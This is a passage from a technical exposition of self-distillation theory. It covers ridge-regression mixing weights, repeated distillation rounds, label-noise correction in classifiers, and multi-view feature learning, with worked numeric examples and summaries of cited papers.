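The student with the best weight is therefore strictly better than its teacher at every penalty where the slope of the teacher's error isn't zero. The sign of $\xi^*$ is opposite to that of the slope, so it is positive if the teacher needs more regularization and negative if it has too much. Dang and colleagues make few assumptions. The result holds for the particular training set at hand, the true relationship need not be linear, and the test examples may come from a different distribution. The result also extends to kernel ridge regression.

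The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because $\xi$ may take any real value. A quadratic with a non-zero slope at $\xi = 0$ always dips below its starting value on one side, so mixing a teacher with almost any second model would improve it if we knew the right weight. The link to the teacher's own error curve is more useful. It also implies that if a ridge teacher has too much regularization, every positive $\xi$ makes the student worse than the teacher, including every value that practitioners normally try. On real datasets, Dang and colleagues found that the best weight lay between 0 and 1 only for a narrow range of penalties.

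### Comparison with a well-tuned teacher

At the penalty that is best for the teacher, the slope is zero and one round of distillation does not reduce the error. A student can beat the best teacher only by learning from a worse one. In the example, the teacher at $c = 0.1$ has twice the error of the teacher at $c = 0.36$, yet its student has 31% less error than the better teacher. This advantage is much larger than the 3% found earlier for pure distillation, measured on the training inputs.

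Das and Sanghavi give a condition under which such an advantage exists, though it doesn't determine how large the advantage is. The condition holds, for instance, if directions with larger eigenvalues also have larger true coefficients. They regard this as realistic when only a few singular values are large and there is enough noise. But they also prove that for some data, one round of self-distillation can't improve the best ridge fit at any noise level.

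Dang and colleagues replace this condition with a test of curvature. If $c^*$ is the best penalty for the teacher, some student does better than every ridge fit whenever

$$D(c^*) < \frac{(c^*)^2}{2}\,R''(c^*)$$

The right side is large when the teacher's error rises steeply on both sides of its minimum. The left side is small when the teacher and the purely distilled student nearly agree. Dang and colleagues checked the inequality on four datasets. It held for BlogFeedback (comments on blog posts) and Air Quality (sensor readings), and on both the best student beat the best ridge fit. It failed for a crime dataset and for CIFAR-10 images described by a pretrained network's features, and the best student showed no such gain on either. Real networks do gain from self-distillation on CIFAR-10, but ridge regression on fixed network features gained nothing there once the penalty was set correctly,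 which is a reason not to read too much into these theorems.

Self-distillation can make tuning the penalty less important even when no student can beat the best ridge fit. Dang and colleagues analyze such a case, in which the data have equal variance in every direction, the true signal is spread randomly over those directions, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of variables. With a signal twice as strong as the noise and five examples per variable, a student of a teacher with almost no penalty comes within 0.01% of the best possible error. The mixing weight has to be enormous in that case, because such a teacher leaves almost no residual to subtract.

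### Choosing the weight from data

All these gains assume the best $\xi$, and the formula for it contains the unknown noise and the unknown true coefficients. Borup and Andersen estimate it from validation examples, labeled examples that neither model has seen. They first train a purely distilled student and then compute

$$\xi^* = \frac{\langle \hat y_{\text{pure}}-\hat y_{\text{teacher}},\; y-\hat y_{\text{teacher}}\rangle}{\|\hat y_{\text{pure}}-\hat y_{\text{teacher}}\|^2}$$

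on the validation set. This is a regression with a single coefficient: how far should we move from the teacher's predictions towards the purely distilled student's to come closest to the labels? It is the validation-set version of $(R-C)/D$.

Dang and colleagues' one-shot method needs no validation set. It estimates $R$, $C$ and the purely distilled student's error from the training residuals. These residuals are too small because both models depend on the labels, so the method corrects them with generalized cross-validation, which divides them by $1 - \text{df}/n$. Here $n$ is the number of examples and df, the effective number of parameters, is the sum of the shrinkage factors, which are $s_j$ for the teacher and $s_j^2$ for the purely distilled student. The method needs no search over $\xi$ or refitting for each candidate value. Dang and colleagues prove that its estimate converges to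 the true $\xi^*$ as the numbers of examples and variables grow in proportion. In their experiments, the estimated error followed the measured test error closely, especially when training and test data were similar, and the method correctly picked negative weights for teachers with too much regularization.

There is no such guarantee for neural networks. Borup and Andersen still applied their formula to ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, over five rounds with four repeats, and compared the estimated weights with ten fixed ones. The estimated weights did about as well as the best fixed weight but required one extra network per round. The formula assumes that a network trained on blended labels predicts a blend of what two separately trained networks would predict, which is exactly true only in kernel regression.

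### Many rounds with the same weight

Suppose that every round blends the original labels with the latest student's predictions, using the same $\xi$ and the same penalty. If the latest student's factor along some direction is $b$, the next student's factor is $s(1-\xi+\xi b)$. For $\xi$ between 0 and 1, Borup and Andersen prove that the factors fall from round to round, but not to zero. They converge to

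$$\frac{d}{d + c/(1-\xi)}$$

which is the factor of a single ridge fit with penalty $c/(1-\xi)$. The labels dampen the regularization that pure distillation builds up without limit. If the labels have a weight of 0.25, an endless chain of students ends up with four times the teacher's penalty and goes no further.

The labels also weaken the sparsification. With a fixed weight on them, the ratio between the factors of a strong and a weak direction no longer grows without limit. It converges to the ratio for a ridge fit and may fall along the way. An endless chain therefore has no advantage over changing the penalty. In the two-eigenvalue example, the best such chain has $\xi = 0.72$ and an error of 0.171, the same as the best ridge fit, while a single round with $\xi = 1.79$ reaches 0.118. Borup and Andersen say practitioners should tune the label weight to control the amount of regularization,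 and they found that convergence usually takes fewer than ten rounds.

### A separate weight for each round

Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, keep the penalty the same in every round but let $\xi$ vary. After $k$ rounds the student's factor is $s$ times a polynomial of degree $k$ in $s$. The weights set the coefficients, and the only restriction is that the polynomial equals 1 at $s = 1$, so each round adds one degree of freedom.

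Each direction has its own best factor, the $a^2/(a^2+\gamma^2)$ derived earlier, where $a$ is the size of the signal in the labels along that direction. If the data matrix has rank $r$, the inputs vary in $r$ independent directions, so there are $r$ factors to set. Pareek and colleagues prove that $r$ rounds are enough to set them all to their best values if the $r$ singular values are all different, and that no other choice of weights or larger number of rounds can do better.

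In the example, $r = 2$ and the best factors are 0.909 and 0. Two rounds with weights −1.1 and 4.44 produce exactly these factors, giving an error of 0.091. The first student is useful only as an intermediate step. It keeps 100% of the labels along the strong direction and 77.5% along the weak one, and its error of 0.70 is twice the teacher's.

The largest gains occur when the signal lies along one direction and the other $r-1$ directions contain only noise. Ideal factors then remove the noise from all the other directions. If the singular values are also fairly similar and the signal is strong, a ridge fit has to keep the noise along all $r$ directions to avoid losing the signal. For a family of such problems, Pareek and colleagues prove that $r$ rounds of self-distillation reach an expected error of at most $\gamma^2/n$ on the training inputs, while every ridge fit has an error of at least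 $0.98\,r\gamma^2/n$, which is at least 98 times as large when $r = 100$.

They also prove a gap of order $r$ over a single round, but with a tiny constant. Their lower bound on the error after one round is $(0.99/2^9)\,r\gamma^2/n$, which exceeds the error after $r$ rounds only if the rank $r$ is above about 517. At lower ranks, the theorem doesn't show that repeated rounds beat one well-weighted round.

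The gain depends on both assumptions. If all the singular values are equal, every direction has the same $s$, so no polynomial in $s$ can treat two directions differently. A ridge fit then matches any number of rounds. Nearly equal values cause a milder problem, because the weights needed to separate them become very large. The gain also disappears if the true coefficients have the same size along every direction, because the best factor is then $d/(d+\gamma^2/\theta^2)$, which is a ridge factor with $c = \gamma^2/\theta^2$. The signal has to favor some directions over others, but Pareek and colleagues don't require it to follow the strongest direction.

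For real data, they used the fact that the error is quadratic in a suitable combination of the weights. With one round, the validation errors of three students, trained with $\xi = -1$, 0 and 1, determine the whole error curve. They tested one and two rounds on three regression datasets from the public UCI repository. On Air Quality, the mean squared error on test data was 2.01 for the best ridge fit, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two, a reduction of 47%. Two rounds also gave the lowest error on Airfoil, which covers noise from aircraft wings. Self-distillation brought no improvement on the third dataset, which covers the energy use of household appliances.

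The 47% should be treated with some caution. It came from weights of −0.9 and −16.2, so the second student trained with a weight of 17.2 on the labels and a large negative weight on its teacher's predictions. These weights are very far from what anyone uses with neural networks. The Air Quality data also change over time. Dang and colleagues use them as an example of test data that differ from the training data, and in their experiment a single round was enough for a large gain. The size of the benefit on this dataset seems to depend on how one splits it.

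### A separate penalty for each round

If every round uses the same penalty, self-distillation may need as many rounds as the data have dimensions, even with the best weights. Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026) show in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* that far fewer rounds are enough for a common type of data if the penalty can change too. They study data with spiked covariance, where the inputs vary equally in every direction except a few, called spikes, along which they vary more. They assume that the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of variables, and that the true signal lies partly along each spike and partly outside the spikes.

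Their comparison class, spectral shrinkage estimators, covers any method that rescales each direction of the data by a continuous function of its eigenvalue. It includes ridge regression, gradient descent stopped after any number of steps and, in the limit, principal components regression, which keeps the strongest directions and drops the rest. Lecoiu and colleagues show that for $m$ spikes, the best function is a ratio of two polynomials, with degree $m$ in the numerator and $m+1$ in the denominator. This is equivalent to a weighted sum of $m+1$ ridge fits with different penalties. A teacher followed by $m$ rounds of distillation, each with its own penalty and weight, produces exactly such a sum. So $m$ rounds are optimal, and Lecoiu and colleagues prove that fewer rounds are strictly worse. Ridge regression, which is zero rounds, is therefore not optimal if there is even one spike.

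The result explains the gain but is awkward to apply, because exactly $m$ of the $m+1$ penalties are negative. A negative penalty rewards large coefficients, and the loss may then have no minimum, so Lecoiu and colleagues define the student by a formula instead of by training. Their second main theorem is closer to practice. It shows that with any fixed positive penalty, such as 1, and suitable weights, the error approaches the optimum as the number of rounds grows, for spiked covariance and much more general kinds. For spiked data, using the same penalty throughout is still strictly worse than the optimum after any finite number of rounds. They also extend generalized cross-validation to many rounds. With the penalty fixed, all the weights can be chosen by solving a single convex optimization problem, and the number of rounds need only grow like the logarithm of the number of examples for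 the error to approach the optimum.

The advantage disappears for isotropic data, whose variance is the same in every direction. Ridge regression with penalty $\gamma^2 p/r^2$ (in the convention used here, with $p$ variables and a true coefficient vector of length $r$) is then optimal in the whole class. Dang and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a random signal, and it fits the theorem of Pareek and colleagues about coefficients of equal size. A finite sample of isotropic data still has unequal eigenvalues, but they arise by chance and are unrelated to where the signal is. On average the signal is spread evenly over the directions of the sample, and ridge regression already shrinks each direction by the best amount.

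Lecoiu and colleagues calculated how much there is to gain when spikes exist by comparing the limiting error, excluding the noise in new labels, with that of the best ridge fit in several cases.

| Spikes | Variables per example | Largest reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 44.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 7 | 29.5% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 12.3% |

These are the largest reductions over a range of spike strengths. The share of the signal's squared length that lies along the spikes is 36% in the one-spike cases and about 70% in the two-spike cases. The gains are much bigger when variables outnumber examples, as parameters do in large neural networks, though the analogy is loose. In a simulation with 700 examples and 1,400 variables, the optimal student beat ridge regression and principal components regression at every spike strength, but its settings came from the true parameters, which no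 practitioner would know. Another simulation tested the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero and that the theory doesn't cover. One round of distillation improved the lasso at every teacher penalty, and the best teacher for distillation again had a different penalty from the best lasso.

### When more rounds hurt

Mobahi and colleagues prove that pure distillation ends in collapse. Pareek and colleagues state that more rounds always help if the weights are right, and Dang and colleagues prove that the error never rises. These results are compatible because they concern different procedures. The table applies several of these procedures to the two-eigenvalue example, all with $c = 0.1$.

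| Procedure | Weights ξ | Kept, strong direction | Kept, weak direction | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | none | 90.9% | 50.0% | 0.341 |
| Pure distillation, 1 round | 1 | 82.6% | 25.0% | 0.161 |
| Pure distillation, 2 rounds | 1, 1 | 75.1% | 12.5% | 0.134 |
| Pure distillation, 3 rounds | 1, 1, 1 | 68.3% | 6.3% | 0.151 |
| Best weight, 1 round | 1.79 | 76.2% | 5.4% | 0.118 |
| Original labels each round, best weight in turn | 1.79, 0.86 | 72.3% | 9.4% | 0.138 |
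| Blended labels carried forward, best weight in turn | 1.79, −1.64 | 87.5% | 9.8% | 0.102 |
| Original labels each round, weights tuned together | −1.10, 4.44 | 90.9% | 0% | 0.091 |

Under pure distillation, the error eventually rises, as before. Re-optimizing the weight in each round prevents this only if some weight would reproduce the previous student. Dang and colleagues ensure this by carrying the blended labels forward. Their second round mixes the first student's blended labels with its predictions, so a weight of 0 reproduces the first student, and the best weight can't do worse. In the example, the second round uses a negative weight to restore some of the strong direction that the first round removed.

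Most descriptions of repeated self-distillation, including Borup and Andersen's, use the original labels again in every round. A weight of 0 then reproduces the teacher, and there may be no weight that reproduces the latest student. Dang and colleagues observed that a second round can be worse than the first, even at its best weight. This happens in the example, where the error rises from 0.118 to 0.138.

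Pareek and colleagues also reuse the original labels, but they choose all the weights together to minimize the final student's error. Under this rule, allowing more rounds never increases the final error, because setting the first weight to 0 makes the first student a copy of the teacher, and the remaining rounds can then repeat the shorter chain. A student in the middle of the chain may still be much worse than the teacher. The proofs assume that we know the best weights. If we estimate them from validation data, each additional weight increases the risk of overfitting that data, which the proofs don't account for.

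### Fixed weights and synthetic data

Researchers who study model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on machine-generated data, also examine how to weight real against generated labels, but they get quite different numbers. He and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, analyze a process in which each round combines new real data with data generated by the previous model, always at the same weight. If the amounts of real and generated data stay the same, the best weight on the real data is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618, which means $\xi \approx 0.382$. Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, find the same number for regression without a penalty when there are more variables than examples. In all the settings they cover, the real data should get at least half the weight.

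Estimating an average shows where the number comes from. Say that the mean of each new batch of real data has variance 1, and that generating a batch from the previous estimate adds variance 1 to that estimate's own variance $V$. In the long run,

$$V = (1-\xi)^2 + \xi^2(V+1)$$

Solving for $V$ and minimizing it over $\xi$ gives $\xi = (3-\sqrt5)/2 \approx 0.382$ and $V \approx 0.618$. Real data alone would give a variance of 1, so generated data help at this weight, but they are harmful when their weight exceeds 2/3.

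When each round of training uses new data, the previous model's predictions help because they contain information from earlier batches of real data. The noise is independent from round to round, so a negative weight would only add to it, and the best weight stays between 0 and 1. Self-distillation has no earlier batches. The student benefits instead because the teacher's predictions and the original labels contain the same noise in different proportions. A negative weight on one can cancel noise in the other, so the best weight often falls outside that range.

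A fixed weight between 0 and 1 works poorly for self-distillation when the teacher has too much regularization. Dang and colleagues compared 20 rounds at the best fixed weight in that range with one round at an unrestricted weight, and the restriction mattered most for such teachers. Borup and Andersen's limit explains this, because a fixed weight between 0 and 1 can only raise the effective penalty. Dang and colleagues also prove that, for isotropic data with a random signal, mixing the teacher with a student trained on its predictions for new, unlabeled inputs is never better than doing the same with the original inputs. This result assumes equal numbers of new and original inputs and the best weight for each mixture.

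## Proofs about classifiers trained on partly wrong labels

Noise in regression shifts each label by some amount, whereas a wrong label in classification is the wrong class. A student classifier is more accurate than its teacher only if it ranks the right class first on examples where the teacher did not. The proofs about classifiers therefore give conditions under which the top class changes. In most of them, the change comes from averaging across similar examples.

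### How averaging corrects a label

Suppose three of ten near-identical photos of dogs are labeled "cat". With dog coded as 1 and cat as 0, the labels average 0.7. Suppose also that a trained model predicts, for each photo, 0.4 times the photo's own target plus 0.6 times the group's average target. A prediction above 0.5 counts as "dog".

The teacher predicts 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for a mislabeled photo, which is wrong, and 0.82 for a correctly labeled one. The ten predictions still average 0.7. The student's target for the mislabeled photo is now 0.42 instead of 0, so it predicts 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.588, which is right. Its predictions for the correctly labeled photos fall from 0.82 to 0.748 but are still right. The teacher got the mislabeled photo wrong because it gave the evidence for "dog" in the other nine labels too little weight relative to the photo's own label.

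Each further round of distillation multiplies the weight of an example's own label by 0.4 and leaves the average unchanged. The method therefore depends on the average being on the correct side of 0.5.

| Mislabeled photos out of ten | Group average | Mislabeled photo: teacher | Mislabeled photo: student | Correctly labeled photo: teacher | Correctly labeled photo: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
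| 1 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.756 | 0.94 | 0.916 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.588 | 0.82 | 0.748 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.504 | 0.76 | 0.664 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.420 | 0.70 | 0.580 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.336 | 0.64 | 0.496 |

With one wrong label, the teacher already classifies all ten photos correctly. With three or four, only the student does. With five, the predictions approach 0.5 from both sides but never cross it, so more rounds of distillation don't help. With six, the teacher still gets the four correctly labeled photos right, but the student gets even those wrong.

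### The averaging formula

*Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) derives a rule of this form for any number of classes. It studies linear probing, in which a frozen pretrained network turns each image into a list of features and training fits only a final softmax layer, here with a ridge penalty. The published version, *Rethinking Self-Distillation*, stresses that explanations based on learning new features cannot apply in this setting.

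Their derivation makes two simplifications. All feature vectors have length 1, and the similarity (inner product) of two examples takes only two values, $g$ if they belong to the same true class and a smaller $h$ if they don't. A straight line also replaces the softmax, which is accurate when the logits are small. Under pure distillation, the prediction for a training example after $t$ fits, counting the teacher's as the first, is

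$$p^t\,(\text{own label}) + (q^t-p^t)\,(\text{average label in its true class}) + (1-q^t)\,(\text{equal probabilities})$$

The dog photos correspond to $p = 0.4$ and $q = 1$. In general, with $n$ examples in each of $K$ classes,

$$p = \frac{1-g}{1-g+c}, \qquad q = \frac{1-g+n(g-h)}{1-g+n(g-h)+c}$$

where $c$ is $K^2n$ times their penalty. Both are shrinkage factors. The small eigenvalue, $1-g$, belongs to patterns that vary within a class, where most random labeling errors fall, and the large one to patterns that separate the classes. Label averaging is thus the regularization effect that Mobahi and colleagues described, in a setting where the weak directions contain the noise.

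Jeong and Chung prove that the model classifies everything correctly if, in every class, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of each wrong label by more than

$$\frac{1}{(q/p)^t-1}$$

For the dog photos, the gap between the shares is 0.4. The teacher needs a gap of 0.67 to correct the wrong labels, and the student needs 0.19. When the noise is uniform, a model corrects either all of the wrong labels or none. A model that misses its threshold corrects none, so its error rate equals the noise rate.

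When there are more than two classes, the correct label can be recovered without being in the majority. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong at random, the correct label still makes up 20% of the total, and each of the others about 9%. When half the labels in a group are wrong, the correct one can still be recovered unless all the wrong labels are the same.

One round of distillation may not be enough to correct wrong labels. In Jeong and Chung's numerical example with ten classes, $p$ is 0.495 and $q$ is 0.664. The required gap is above 1 for both the teacher and the first student, so neither can correct any labels. By the formula, the second student can correct up to about 27% random label noise, and the fourth up to about 63%.

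Because $q$ is below 1, every prediction eventually approaches equal probabilities. Accuracy doesn't collapse along with confidence in this model, because the last term of Jeong and Chung's formula adds the same amount to each class and can't change the ranking. Their accuracy condition gets easier to meet with every round, although they expect the loss of confidence to hurt accuracy.

They also propose training the student on the teacher's top two classes, each with probability one half. This technique is borrowed from partial label learning, where each example comes with a set of candidate labels. If the correct label is the most common label among the examples of each class, the teacher ranks the true class first or second for every training example, even a mislabeled one. Every target then includes the true class, and one round of distillation is enough for perfect accuracy. On CIFAR-100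 with 85% random noise, a linear probe scored 35.3%, an ordinary student 38.3% and a student with two candidates 42.2%. At 70% noise, the ordinary student was slightly better, with 52.9% against 52.0%.

### The range of flip rates in which the student wins

Das and Sanghavi earlier proved a two-class result without simply assuming that the output is linear. In their model, a randomly chosen fraction $\rho$ of the labels in each class is wrong. The classes are the same size, feature vectors have length 1, and two different examples have similarity $g$ if they share a class and 0 otherwise. Teacher and student are logistic regressions with the same ridge penalty $\lambda$, and the student sees only the teacher's soft labels.

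The result depends on $r = (1-g)/(8n\lambda)$, which measures how strongly the model follows each example's own label. For $r$ between 0.10 and 0.54 and a very large dataset, the student reaches 100% accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy is only $1-\rho$, whenever

$$\max\left(\frac{1.08-r}{2.08},\,\frac{1+r}{3.7}\right) < \rho < 1-\frac{0.51\,(1+r)^2}{1+2r}$$

At $r = 0.2$ this covers flip rates from 42.3% to 47.5%, and at $r = 0.4$ from 37.8% to 44.4%. The true range is wider. At flip rates below that range the teacher is already perfect, and at rates above it the student repeats all the teacher's errors.

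These constants come from the averaging rule. If a straight line replaces the sigmoid (the two-class softmax), the weight on an example's own label is $r/(1+r)$. The student then beats the teacher for flip rates between $(1-r)/2$ and $1-(1+r)^2/(2+4r)$, or 40% to 48.6% at $r = 0.2$. Das and Sanghavi bound the error of that approximation, and their interval is narrower to allow for it. They also prove that the student's predictions vary less within a class than the teacher's do. In the dog photo example, the spread falls from 0.40 to 0.16. They compare this to the reduction in variance in regression.

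The assumption of equal similarities looks extreme, but Dang and colleagues note that Jeong and Chung found support for it in pretrained features from six image datasets. Das and Sanghavi argue that for large datasets the similarities only need to equal $g$ on average.

A more serious problem is that the theorems may not hold for new data. Both are stated for accuracy on the whole population, but the proofs calculate predictions for training examples and treat the two accuracies as equal in the limit of a large dataset. A new example has no training label of its own that could distort its prediction. Under the same similarities, its prediction depends only on the class averages, so the teacher already classifies it correctly whenever the correct label is the most common one. The standard argument for equating the two accuracies also needs a fixed number of features, whereas $n$ distinct examples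 with equal similarities need at least $n$ features. It is safer to read the theorems as results about correcting wrong training labels.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

With real features, similarity varies between pairs of images, so a wrong label can also cause errors on new images that resemble the mislabeled one. Das and Sanghavi tested this with linear probes on pretrained networks and measured accuracy on separate test images. They corrupted labels at random, among similar classes (hierarchical corruption), or among the five classes that were most confusing for a teacher trained on clean labels (adversarial corruption). The table shows the student's gain in percentage points under pure distillation with ResNet-34 features.

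| Dataset | Corruption | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | random | −0.04 | 2.51 | 6.14 | 8.54 |
| Caltech-256 | adversarial | −0.04 | 2.32 | 5.08 | 5.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | random | −0.23 | 0.63 | 1.34 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | hierarchical | −0.23 | 1.19 | 2.80 | 4.19 |
| Food-101 | random | −0.37 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| Food-101 | adversarial | −0.37 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

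The gain grows with label corruption in every row, as the denoising account predicts. With clean labels, full networks gain one to two points on CIFAR-100, while these linear probes lose 0.2 points. This suggests that the gain in full networks comes from something that linear probes lack.

Mixing weights above 1 helped further at 50% corruption. On Caltech-256 with random errors, the gain rose from 8.5 points at $\xi = 1$ to 10.0 at $\xi = 1.5$. With VGG-16 features, it rose from 2.0 points to 5.9 at $\xi = 3.5$. On Food-101 with ResNet-34 features, the difference was only 0.02 points. At 30% corruption, weights above 1 also beat smaller ones on Stanford Cars and Flowers-102. The dog photos show why anti-learning can work here. At $\xi = 1.67$, the blended target is 0.7 for all ten photos, so the original labels no longer mislead the student about individual photos.

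In these main experiments, Das and Sanghavi used the same penalty for the student and the teacher, and it was the first value they tried. Poor tuning of the teacher may therefore again explain part of the gain.

### Overlapping classes and tuned teachers

Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, address both problems. They calculate the error on new examples directly, and they tune the teacher as carefully as the student. Their data form two round clouds of points, one for each class, which overlap so that even the best classifier makes mistakes. An example with $N$ features is

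$$x = \pm\frac{v}{\sqrt N} + \sqrt{\Delta}\,z$$

where the sign gives the true class, $v$ points from the midpoint between the clouds to one of their centers, $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\Delta$ sets the size of the noise. Each training label is wrong with probability $\theta$. The classifier is linear, with a weight vector and an offset called the bias, and each student trains only on the previous model's predictions. These can be hard labels or soft labels at any temperature.

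If the classes are equally large and the bias is zero, the error depends only on the angle between the weight vector and $v$, so self-distillation helps if it turns the weights towards $v$. As the numbers of examples and features grow with their ratio fixed at $\alpha$, the average error is determined by a small set of equations, which Takanami and colleagues use to search for the best penalties and temperatures. They then compare the best possible student with the best possible teacher.

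Takanami and colleagues derive their equations with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. To average over random datasets, the method solves the problem for a whole number of copies of the system, then lets that number go to zero, assuming the formula also holds for fractions. This is not a rigorous proof, and they present their formulas as results, not theorems. Their simulations agree well with the formulas.

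With no label noise, the best student's error rate is less than 0.4 percentage points below the best teacher's across the dataset sizes and cloud widths that Takanami and colleagues tried. With noise, the gain reaches about 2 points in the heat maps on their conference poster. The gain is largest when many labels are wrong and there are enough examples to correct them, and hard labels are nearly as good as soft ones there. Soft labels have a clear advantage only when there is little noise or little data, where the total gain is small. Takanami and colleagues conclude that denoising through hard labels is the main reason for the improvement.

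Hard labels can remove noise only if the teacher already overrules some of the labels it was given. A teacher with a well-tuned penalty can do that, but the teacher in the dog-photo example does not. Turning its 0.42 into a hard label gives back the original wrong label, and the student learns nothing from it. The averaging theorems cover teachers that don't overrule their labels, which need soft labels to help the student.

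The evidence against dark knowledge is also limited because it comes from problems with two classes. With only one wrong class, a soft label can convey confidence but can't show that a dog resembles a wolf more than it resembles a car. Testing whether that information matters requires experiments on deep networks with many classes.

Dataset size has a strong effect. With equal classes and 40% of the labels wrong, Takanami and colleagues find three regimes:

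- With fewer than about 0.2 examples per feature, even ten rounds bring little improvement, because the teacher is too poor to correct labels.
- With more than about 10, three rounds nearly match a teacher trained on clean labels, but the noisy teacher was already good.
- In between, the error keeps falling over many rounds, and the total gain is largest.

Too many rounds can still reduce the classifier to random guessing. For very strong penalties and equal classes, they derive that the error tends to 50% whenever $\alpha < \Delta^2$. Accuracy does not collapse this way in Jeong and Chung's formula. The overlap with $v$ peaks in the first few rounds, while the random part of the predictions keeps growing. Stopping near the peak does almost as well as optimizing every setting.

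Unequal class sizes cause another problem because the penalty shrinks the weights but not the bias. A penalty strong enough to improve the direction of the weights leaves the bias too large relative to them, so the model assigns most examples to one class. Takanami and colleagues fix the bias at the tuned teacher's value and let later rounds change only the weights. With a 40:60 split, this improves both the direction of the weights and the relative size of the bias, and brings the error close to the lowest possible.

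They tested the theory on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, flipping 40% of the labels and training only the last layer of a pretrained network. With ResNet-18 features, the student gained about 5% at medium dataset sizes and almost nothing at large ones. Hard labels provided much of the gain, and soft labels became relatively more important as the dataset shrank. The gains were smaller with ResNet-50 features, which produced a better teacher. The predicted decline for very small datasets did not appear, because observing it would have required datasets too small to test.

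### Noise beyond the student's threshold

In all the averaging theorems, the student corrects nothing above some noise level. Dang and colleagues prove that extrapolation can remove this limit. They study prediction-only distillation, in which a developer can query a finished classifier, the teacher, but no longer has its training data. The developer collects new, unlabeled inputs, uses the teacher to assign them hard labels, and trains a student on them. The teacher is wrong on a fraction $\rho$ of each class, and the similarities are as in Das and Sanghavi's theorem.

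Dang and colleagues show that the student repeats all of the teacher's mistakes if $\rho$ lies between a threshold $\rho_0$ and 50%. The threshold depends on the similarity and the penalty. Under the rule for the dog photos, a model trained on hard labels predicts $0.6(1-\rho)$ for a mislabeled photo. This equals 0.5 when $\rho$ is one sixth, so $\rho_0$ is one sixth.

The student's predictions have nevertheless moved in the right direction. In the group with three errors, the prediction for a mislabeled photo rises from the teacher's 0 to the student's 0.42. Dang and colleagues combine the finished predictions as

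$$(1-\xi)\,(\text{teacher's prediction}) + \xi\,(\text{student's prediction})$$

Here $\xi$ mixes the outputs of two models, not two parts of a loss. At $\xi = 1.5$, the mislabeled photos reach 0.63 and the others fall from 1 to 0.73, so all ten are classified correctly. Any weight between 1.19 and 2.78 works for this group. The range narrows as $\rho$ approaches 50%, but Dang and colleagues prove that a suitable weight exists for every $\rho$ below 50%. The same is true when the student's soft predictions are mixed with those of a second student trained on the first one's outputs.

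With a suitably strong penalty, extrapolating from these two students can give perfect accuracy even when more than half of the teacher's labels are wrong. Both students are then wrong about every example, but the second one's predictions are closer to 0.5, so extrapolating far enough from the first through the second moves every prediction across 0.5 to the correct side. This is less remarkable than it sounds, since anyone who knew that a two-class classifier was always wrong could invert its answers.

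The developer can't find the best weight for the student from predictions alone. That weight is 0 if the teacher is right and 1 if the student is right, but the unlabeled inputs and the two models' outputs look the same in both cases. A small set of labeled examples lets the developer estimate the weight. For regression, Dang and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the best weight as the labeled set grows, with no further training. They also prove that the best mixture beats a ridge teacher for almost every pair of penalties, though more unlabeled data doesn't always help.

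Their CIFAR-100 experiment, with linear probes and 20% hierarchical corruption, supports mixing the teacher and student more than it supports extrapolating past the student. At the weakest penalty, the teacher scored 52.8%, the student 53.1% and the mixture 54.5%, with $\xi = 10.5$. Across all penalties, the best teacher reached 57.7%, the best student 57.3% and the best mixture 59.0%. The best mixture used the same penalty as the best teacher, at which the student scored only 47.3%. The mixture's weight was $\xi = -17.8$, which moves the prediction away from the student's, as in pro-learning.

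## Proofs about networks that learn different features from different random starts

In the proofs so far, teacher and student share a fixed set of features and differ only in how heavily they weight each one. Image networks learn their features during training, and two networks with the same architecture and data can learn different features because they start from different random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li base their theory on this difference. Their theory does not assume label noise, so it could explain why full networks gain from self-distillation on clean labels when linear probes do not.

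Allen-Zhu and Li's theory began with ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks trained separately on the same data. An ensemble of ten ResNet-34 networks is about 5 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-100 than a single ResNet-34. A single student of the same architecture trained on the ensemble's soft labels can gain part of this improvement. A single network can therefore represent a more accurate solution, so Allen-Zhu and Li ask why training on the original labels doesn't find it.

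### Two classes and four features

Their example has two classes. Features $v_1$ and $v_2$ belong to class 1, features $v_3$ and $v_4$ to class 2, and any one of them is enough to identify its class. A car, for instance, is recognizable by its wheels, its headlights or its windows, but a photo taken from the front may not show the wheels. The images of class 1 look like this:

| Share of class 1 | Strength of v₁ | Strength of v₂ | Strength of either v₃ or v₄ |
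|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Class 2 follows the same pattern with the two classes' features swapped. The 80% are multi-view data, and the other 20% are single-view data. The faint feature in the last column represents a resemblance between classes, such as headlights that look a little like a cat's eyes.

A network trained on hard labels quickly learns one feature per class, say $v_1$ and $v_3$. These two features are enough to correctly classify all the multi-view images and half of the single-view ones, or 90% of the training set. An example's effect on the weights is proportional to how far the network's probability for the right class falls short of 1, so these images soon have almost no influence. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn a new feature from them. Instead, it memorizes them by fitting the random noise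 in each image, and reaches 100% training accuracy. The memorized noise doesn't help with new images, so test accuracy stays at 90%.

The accuracy in the example as stated is 92.5% rather than 90%, because the faint feature in a difficult image is sometimes one the network never learned. Both classes then score zero, and a guess is right half the time. This is rare with many classes, because an image then nearly always contains some faint feature that the network has learned.

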